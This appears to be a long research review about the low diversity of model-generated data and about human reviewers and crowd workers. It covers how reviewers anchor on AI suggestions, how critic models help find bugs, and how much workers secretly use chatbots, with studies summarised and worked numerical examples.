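Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models may widen the range of drafts less than expected. They had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

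It is hard to know how worrying a similarity of 0.8 is without a comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they differ in topic, length and format. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as only a guide to the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a more demanding comparison, using pairs of answers from the original study that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, about 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

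The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model read 2,150 of the original answers and found a river in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, and the rest compared time to many other things, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The answers are therefore even more concentrated than two groups would suggest, although time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

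Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and perhaps most would do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from crowd workers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request to tell the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the answers' embeddings varied in about three times as many independent directions. Among answers that a model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the model failed to classify many more answers. The new prompt clearly made the language more varied, but it is less clear that it produced more ideas.

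Raising the temperature may add little variety to a heavily tuned model's output. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases, the favoured option's log-probability was more than 14 above the alternative's, making it over a million times as likely. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

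### Raters who prefer the familiar

Padmakumar and He found the problem with the model tuned on human feedback and not with the original one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that the feedback itself is partly responsible. Psychologists have long found that people like things that are familiar and easy to take in. If raters give extra credit for familiarity, the score they give an answer y is roughly

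r(y) = true quality + α log p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that an untuned model gives to the answer, and α measures how much raters favour predictable text.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a predecessor of the HelpSteer3 dataset. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable answer in each pair tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one untuned model to measure predictability and 0.65 using another.

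Even a small α can make a model much less varied. The usual tuning method maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the untuned model. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

p(y)^γ · exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters, and because γ is greater than 1, it shifts the distribution toward the answers that were already most common. For example, if α equals β, then γ is 2, and three equally good jokes that started at 70%, 25% and 5% end up at 88%, 11% and 0.5%.

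In the HelpSteer result, ratings rise with predictability among equally correct answers, but this may not all be bias. One correct answer can be clearer or better organised than another, and clear writing may well be easier to predict, so raters who prefer it may be rewarding quality. The result also does not show how much of the loss of variety comes from raters, since the tuning method itself tends to amplify the most common answers.

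Individual raters also have different tastes, which may protect some variety. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs, and raters often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Reward models and model judges matched the average human rating less well on these disputed answers, and on answers of similar quality. If 25 people each keep their own favourites, several kinds of answer will survive, whereas a single reward model trained on their combined judgments may consistently pick one kind.

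Replacing people with model judges doesn't remove the preference for familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. It also reports that tuning makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing as a judge.

Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. A tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and when the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a stale joke. Asking for several jokes produces more variety because the typical response to that request is a range of jokes. The developer can get rarer answers by asking only for those with a probability below 10%.

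On poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests. In another test, which asked for the name of a US state, direct requests kept returning California and Texas, while the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet listed were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of training text.

The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers in one prompt worked about as well without them. On a set of simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o reached 93% coverage after 100 answers without probabilities and 87% with them. A small Llama model reached 92% without them and 94% with them.

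Developers can also correct for familiarity when they choose what to keep. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called DivPO that deliberately keeps good but rare answers. In the bank example, this would raise the acceptance rate for disputed payments.

### Selecting again and again

Many developers train a model on selected output, have the new model write more, and select again. Repeated training can lose rare material by chance, as in model collapse, but selection can also remove common material. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run result of repeating this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their model of selection resembles how people use the image generator Midjourney, which shows a user four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge. One public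 dataset consists of pictures that users picked this way.

They assume that a person sees K candidates and picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r is its score. This extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. When K is large and the next model learns the selected data perfectly,

new share of x = old share × e^r(x) / average of e^r

This is the same reweighting formula as before, with e^r in place of the acceptance rate, and each round applies it to the previous round's result. Suppose reviewers at the bank slightly prefer messages about lost cards and disputed payments, scoring them 0.5 higher than messages about balances. Given one message of each kind, they would choose the preferred kind 62% of the time.

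| Kind of message | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balances | 70% | 59% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Lost cards | 25% | 35% | 70% | 82% | 83% |
| Disputed payments | 5% | 7% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| The account of someone who has died | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A mild preference eventually eliminates the kind that was originally most common. The two preferred kinds have equal scores, so both survive in their original ratio of five to one. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in general, the output converges to the highest-scoring examples the first model could produce, and differences in score vanish. They also show that each round's minimum improvement is proportional to the remaining variance in e^r, where r is an example's score, so the guaranteed improvement shrinks as selection reduces that variance.

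Adding real data in every round prevents this. If a share s of each training set is real, no kind of example can fall below s times its share of the real data. Suppose 3% of real customers' messages concern someone who has died, and real messages make up half of every training set. Messages of that kind will then make up at least 1.5% of every training set, even if the first model never drafted any. Reusing the first model's drafts instead of real messages would also keep the mix stable, but it wouldn't add the missing kind.

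Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average score still rises above its starting level when real data is included. They also prove that the model stays close to the real data if selected output makes up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, that is less than a quarter. A larger share might also be safe, but the proof doesn't cover it.

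They illustrated the theory with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and a program kept 2,500. When the program favoured planes, the model eventually generated almost nothing else. When it favoured the pictures a classifier recognised most confidently, the classes also became unequal in size, even though this rule did not target any class. When real pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average score rose.

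No people made choices in these experiments, and the theory assumes everyone has the same fixed taste. People who disagree as much as Jiang and colleagues' raters did might preserve more variety. But if people share a preference for familiar text, its effect will compound in every round.

### More varied than what?

Whether model drafts are more varied than human writing depends partly on which people wrote it. Models produce less varied wording and ideas than people who each write only a few pieces. Padmakumar and He's writers produced about eight essays each, and most of the people in Li and colleagues' story chains contributed to a single story. Models can more easily match the variety of crowd workers who write in bulk. Labels can be guessed from the hypothesis alone less often in WANLI than in the crowd-written MultiNLI, although they could be guessed more often from GPT-4's unfiltered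 drafts for SNLI than from the workers' sentences.

A new prompt, a higher temperature or an editor will usually make wording more varied than the same model's ordinary output. Diversity scores can overstate the gain, however. SynthBio's ratio of distinct word pairs rose partly because the dataset had shrunk. Prompts and sampling settings also affect diversity of meaning, as measured with embeddings, but researchers should report it alongside label accuracy.

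Coverage matters most for training, but these studies provide the least evidence about it. Rewording a prompt did not clearly add ideas, and rejecting drafts can't add a missing kind of case. A team can count each kind of case in the drafts and again after review, then have people write examples of any kind that is still missing.

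## Do reviewers correct the model or follow it?

A reviewer who accepts a model's draft may have checked it or simply gone along with it, and the finished dataset looks the same either way. Anchoring occurs when a suggestion someone has already seen pulls their judgment toward it. Suppose two people rate the anger in a customer's letter from 1 to 10. One sees no suggested rating and enters 4. The other sees a model's rating of 7, decides it is a little high, and enters 6. Both have read the letter and thought about it, but the second person would probably have given a lower rating without seeing the 7.

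A reviewer can reject an obviously bad draft at a glance, so it does little harm. Rejecting a plausible one requires finding the fault, which can mean going back to the source or redoing the whole task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this on 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit, about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, and 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the task's rules.

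We can't conclude from the 31% that people were deferring to the AI, because many workers evidently didn't understand the rules. One correct suggestion also depended on a fine point of the rules, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly. Most workers wrongly rejected it, which they wouldn't have done if they were simply following the AI. There was also no group working without suggestions, so we can't tell how much anchoring added.

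Omissions are harder still to spot. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal drafting, notes that a lawyer can look up an invented citation, but nothing in a draft shows that a ruling has been left out. The only way to find the gap is to redo the research. Models miss omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Seven of the errors went unnoticed by every reviewer, and all seven were deletions.

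### Labels that move towards the suggestion

Measuring anchoring requires comparing people who see suggestions with people who don't. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* makes this comparison with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five workers tagged each excerpt with any of 20 labels that applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

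One group worked without seeing GPT-4's labels. The others saw them in one of three forms: a list of suggested tags, the same list marked as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

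The ranges cover all three forms, so telling people the suggestions came from AI can't have made much difference. Unanimous agreement was most common when the answers were already highlighted. Suggestions from a Llama model also had a strong effect, with 65% overlap at the three-person threshold.

People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds when shown GPT-4's labels, including the time they spent rating the suggestions. Those who saw the labels felt more confident and said they understood the task and the community better, but they failed about as many check questions as the group working alone (11.6% across all groups). The check questions were easy, so this result rules out only a large loss of attention.

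Some of the movement towards GPT-4's labels may have been an improvement. A worker who sees the tag "Employers" might notice a remark about a boss that they had skimmed past. The task has no answer key, so the experiment can't show how often this happened. But the labels made with GPT-4's help would support different conclusions from those made without it. Unassisted annotators found "Basing decisions on data", one of the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated, in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19.

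### Testing a model on labels it suggested

If reviewers tend to follow a model, their labels make a poor test of that model. Suppose a model sorts 100 complaints into urgent and not urgent and gets 70 right. Reviewers see its labels, correct 10 of the 30 mistakes and leave the rest alone. The reviewed labels are now right for 80 complaints, but they match the model's labels for 90. Anyone who uses them as an answer key will report that the model is 90% accurate. In general, if a is the model's true accuracy and reviewers miss a share m of its mistakes without changing any correct labels, then

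measured accuracy = a + (1 − a) · m

A better model can score lower on the same test. Suppose a second model gets 80 of the complaints right, with its mistakes spread evenly. It will be right on 64 of the 80 complaints that the answer key has right, and wrong on 4 of the 20 that the key has wrong. It therefore matches the key on 68 complaints and scores 68%, 22 points below the weaker model.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports that GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the labels of people working alone. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen them. Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

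High agreement between annotators doesn't show that they are correcting the model rather than following it, because people who see the same suggestion agree with one another more. Beck and colleagues note that studies reporting high quality from reviewed suggestions often rely on agreement, which may overstate quality. A test set is safer if the people who label it haven't seen the output of any model it will be used to test.

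### Specialists who check drafts

Experts have the knowledge that many of the emissions workers lacked, but they also miss many errors. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and physicians missed two thirds of these on average.

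Experienced reviewers seem less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but they often still do. In an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may make fewer errors than this invented one, but rarer errors could be harder to stay alert for.

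Training people about AI doesn't solve the problem either. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave physicians with AI training six cases and let them decide whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3% in the group whose suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases and 84.9% in the group whose suggestions had none. Part of that gap comes from losing good advice in three cases, so it overstates the harm compared with having no AI.

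Other reviewers have done much better. According to *For the record* (2026), clinicians' review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), one draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced one left it in.

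These catch rates probably differ mainly because some errors are easier to check. A doctor who has just dictated a note knows what it should say, while a doctor answering a message may have to search the patient's records. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites evidence that people defer more to AI output as it becomes harder to verify. If so, putting the source beside the draft can improve reviews, whoever the reviewers are.

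Experts also make the opposite mistake. Medical Economics reported in August 2026 that people often override algorithms even when they know the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do this most. In the 2025 study *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. So an expert who changes a draft isn't necessarily correcting it.

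### When the model knows more than the reviewer

Following a model is sensible if it is right more often than the reviewer. A reviewer who would be 70% accurate alone can reach 90% by accepting everything from a model that is 90% accurate. But review improves on the model's output only if the reviewer can tell which suggestions are wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions covering science, long documents, fact-checking and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, while a majority vote of the participants was correct on 49.9%. People were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised the model's score by about 9 points. The best method tested, which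 sent people the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, added 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

The researchers also showed participants GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on a set of questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. The suggestions therefore did no measurable harm on average, but they mostly helped people agree with the model when it was correct. Participants tended to fixate on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

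These participants weren't specialists, and experts would presumably catch more of the model's mistakes on the science questions. But a project that pays ordinary crowd workers to check a model's answers to such questions may get back little more than the model's original answers.

### Critics that look for mistakes

Another approach is to give the reviewer a second model that looks for faults in the first one's output. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on errors in code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers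 used these rankings to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

The researchers tested critiques on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that a contractor had already noticed. Natural bugs were less severe and easier to find, partly because someone had already found them. The human critics were contractors who normally rate ChatGPT's answers. They had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

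Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because people working alone wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the programming libraries. On natural bugs, raters who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63% of the time.

In the team condition, a contractor started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. On natural bugs, the teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those of people working alone. CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones far more often than people did. The teams fell in between, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

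OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. This means that raters preferred the critique written with CriticGPT in 60% of comparisons, not that people using it found 60% more bugs.

CriticGPT also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and, in 24% of cases, judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, since the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Anchoring may also have raised that figure, because a reviewer who has just read about a problem is more likely to see one.

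On hard programming problems, critiques didn't significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions was correct in 20 minutes without running the code. The correct solutions came from sampling ChatGPT many times, but the critic had only one attempt and couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong ones. A critic is therefore least useful on hard problems, where reviewers most need help, unless it is better at the task than the model it checks.

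### Evidence instead of verdicts

A year later, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked in *Human-AI Complementarity* which parts of a model's work to show a reviewer. They built a fact-checking model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and had people rate the sentences the fact-checker was unsure about.

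For the 280 least certain sentences, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time when the model's verdict was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Showing people only the search results and quotations raised these figures to 79.3% and 64.0%, though the second gain could be chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when it was wrong. Warning people that the information might be misleading didn't prevent this.

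The model and the people together did better than either alone. The model was 87.7% accurate on the full set. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of unassisted people replaced its verdicts on the 280 uncertain sentences, and to 91.3% when those people saw the quotations. This is a larger gain than Xu and colleagues found, probably because the fact-checking model's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

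In a later round, when the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, the quotations no longer helped them significantly. The full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A project that gives its reviewers an aid should therefore keep comparing them with reviewers who work without it.

### Ways to keep judgments independent

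The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have people judge before they see the model's suggestion. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. The annotation project *WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows annotators its model's labels only after they have chosen their own, as a check for omissions. In one case, the labels included a clue the annotators had overlooked, that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker.

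People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion can still give up a correct answer afterward. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating didn't show whether the AI had helped. But recording the first answer lets a project send any changed answers to another person. This adds little work for labels, but for a biography or a long report, it would mean writing the whole text first, which defeats the purpose of having a draft.

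Mixing drafts with known mistakes into the normal work doesn't seem to make people more careful. Beck and colleagues gave half of their workers three wrong suggestions at the start, and those workers were no better at catching later errors. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help either. A person's attitude to AI did predict accuracy. Sceptics caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions.

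Planted errors are more useful for estimating how many real ones remain. If reviewers catch a share c of the planted errors and correct k real ones, about k(1 − c)/c real errors are left. Suppose they correct 200 real errors. If they caught 82% of the planted errors, as Beck's workers did with wrong digits, about 44 real errors remain. If the catch rate is 31%, as it was for errors about the rules, about 445 remain. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones. Planting typing errors in a model's fluent prose would make the estimate too low, because reviewers would catch them more easily than the model's real mistakes.

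Adding reviewers helps only if they don't share the same mistake. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong label, independently of the others. A majority will accept it about 16% of the time. If a persuasive suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, a majority will accept it about 68% of the time, so voting does worse than a single reviewer. This is why majority voting among five reviewers didn't remove the anchoring in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In Jain and colleagues' study, where raters saw quotations but no verdict, majority voting raised accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 75.1% to 84.5%. Reviewers who secretly hand the task to the same model aren't independent either.

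The same logic applies to AI reviewers. Litvak's best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But he didn't count false alarms, which would also have accumulated with each extra system.

Sometimes reviewers disagree because the question has no single answer, as with many of WANLI's disputed pairs. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They distinguish five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. A second reviewer can correct a slip, but can't supply information that a text lacks or settle whether a joke is offensive. For subjective questions, a project can keep every person's label instead of the majority's. It has to collect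 those labels before anyone sees the model's suggestion, because seeing the same suggestion can remove the disagreement the project wants to record.

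## Do crowd workers still do the judging themselves?

Having people answer before they see a suggestion works only if they don't get one elsewhere. A worker can paste a draft into a chatbot and submit the chatbot's verdict. The project then pays for human review but gets an automatic filter that it didn't choose and can't test. WANLI's reviewers and SynthBio's editors worked before ChatGPT existed, so their results don't show how well people filter drafts when they can use a chatbot.

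As with anchoring, high agreement doesn't rule this out. Suppose two reviewers agree on 76% of pairs, as WANLI's did. Then 30% of all judgments start coming from one chatbot, which matches a person's label 76% of the time and always gives the same pair the same label. Both judgments come from the chatbot for 9% of pairs, so a project that monitored agreement would see it rise slightly, to 0.09 × 100% + 0.91 × 76%, or 78%.

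### The first estimate

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) gives the first estimate of hidden model use on a crowdsourcing platform. Around the start of June 2023, the researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. The task is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot, and the researchers already had human-written summaries from a similar experiment in 2019. They collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

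General-purpose detectors did badly on this material. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So the researchers trained their own classifier on text from the older experiment and 320 ChatGPT summaries. It was 99% accurate on held-back examples and 97% accurate on abstracts it had never seen.

The classifier rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely to be. With so few summaries, the confidence intervals are wide and together span 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs, which the classifier didn't use, supported its labels. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human. Of the 13 summaries that involved pasting but shared little text with the abstract, it labelled 10 synthetic.

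### From a third of summaries to 1% of submissions

Later estimates of model use range from 1% to 84%, partly because the studies measured different things. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summary task on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) asked research participants whether they used models to help answer open-ended questions. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,201 Prolific users in Germany about their work on the platform. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a short survey about drones and flagged anyone who admitted using a model or whose copying and pasting looked suspicious.

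*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports the only direct measurement of AI use by crowd workers. The researchers obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and looked for conversations that took place during a task. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

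| Source | Platform and date of the data | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Summaries | 33–35% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prolific, published 2025 | People who said they had used a model for open-ended answers | 34% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | People flagged in one survey | 84% |
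| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, summer 2025 | People flagged in the same survey | 8% |
| Romberg and colleagues | Prolific, June 2026 | People who said they used AI to write or choose answers | 6% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Submissions | 1% |

Although the last figure is small, 68% of those 408 people had used ChatGPT on at least one task. They had made about 1,750 submissions each, and 5% of them produced 64% of the assisted ones. The 1% also covers studies of every kind, whereas summarising a medical abstract is a common use for a chatbot.

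The 1% figure could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. Weekly ChatGPT users probably get more help than other workers, but three quarters of them also used other chatbots, whose records the researchers didn't have. People willing to share their chat histories may also have less AI use to hide. The 84% for Mechanical Turk comes from only 49 people, and about 40% of them had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together.

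### What researchers have noticed

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Most worked in language technology or related fields, and many were PhD students. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model use. That figure doesn't measure how common model use is among submissions. If 1% of submissions involve a model, independently of one another, a study with 200 submissions has an 87% chance of including at least one such submission.

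To spot AI use, the 44 researchers most often relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of them. Only five used automatic detectors. Speed is a doubtful clue. The people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else, though the difference could be chance. Style can be more telling. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, one researcher became suspicious because survey answers were long, had few typos and were oddly nice.

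Of the 44, 31 had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. Twenty-five excluded the suspect answers they found, while six kept at least some without special treatment. Seventeen rejected submissions, and 13 took no action against the workers. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

The best evidence from commercial training work is journalism. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), three contractors on OpenAI projects described a ban on using AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for breaking it. One shared what they presented as their own termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

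Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. These reviewers may not use AI, even for translation or grammar. They also may not use AI-detection tools, because the instructions describe them as unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They must not tell contractors which signs made them suspicious. This makes evasion harder but also gives wrongly accused contractors little to respond to.

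Mercor, a company that supplies some of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts ban language models, it invests in tools to detect misuse, and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The article is based on a few anonymous contractors and internal documents, and doesn't report what share of contractors used AI. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%.

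A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, used no chatbot but said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Suppose careful annotators pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If a tenth of annotators choose at random instead, the overall rate falls to 77%, and if they always pick the worse answer, it falls to 72%. Most choices still favor the better answer, so a few such annotators weaken the signal without reversing it. Undisclosed chatbot use could do different damage, because the chatbots' errors and biases would push many annotators' choices in the same direction.

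### Pay, pressure and habit

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of those with target times thought the targets were often too short for accurate work, and 87% regularly got tasks they weren't properly trained for. A union's survey may attract dissatisfied workers, but these conditions are plausible reasons to take shortcuts.

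Better-paid work can be just as insecure. Specialists can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors over $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each per day. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a Mercor contractor who is a writer and had lost work to AI says her project stopped two days after she joined and a manager cancelled it a few days later.

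Boredom matters as well. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they "felt no joy in the work" and had needed a boost.

None of this shows that worse conditions cause more hidden use. On Prolific, Sehgal and colleagues found AI assistance more often in longer and better-paid studies, and found no link with how many tasks a worker did per day. Everyday ChatGPT use was a stronger predictor, with roughly double the odds of assistance for each one-standard-deviation increase. Workers also had little to deter them, since researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a clear ban on AI and received a payment decision.

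### Writing, rating and correcting

Workers have the most to gain from using a chatbot on writing tasks, but those tasks also leave the most evidence of it, in the text and in the record of what workers typed and pasted. Ratings leave almost no evidence, because a "4" from a chatbot looks the same as a "4" from a person. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers, so it doesn't cover ratings.

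Even one-click ratings are vulnerable to AI use. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53% involved a choice, a rating or another answer from a fixed range, and 58% involved free text (some had both). The study doesn't report how common each format was among all submissions, so these figures don't show which format is more vulnerable. Workers are probably more tempted to use AI when they have more to read. Choosing the friendlier of two short replies takes seconds, but annotators in Peng and colleagues' study took about 12 minutes to check one requirement against a long report or coding record.

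Workers may also use little judgment when they rate without a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, so many of the suspected users had probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

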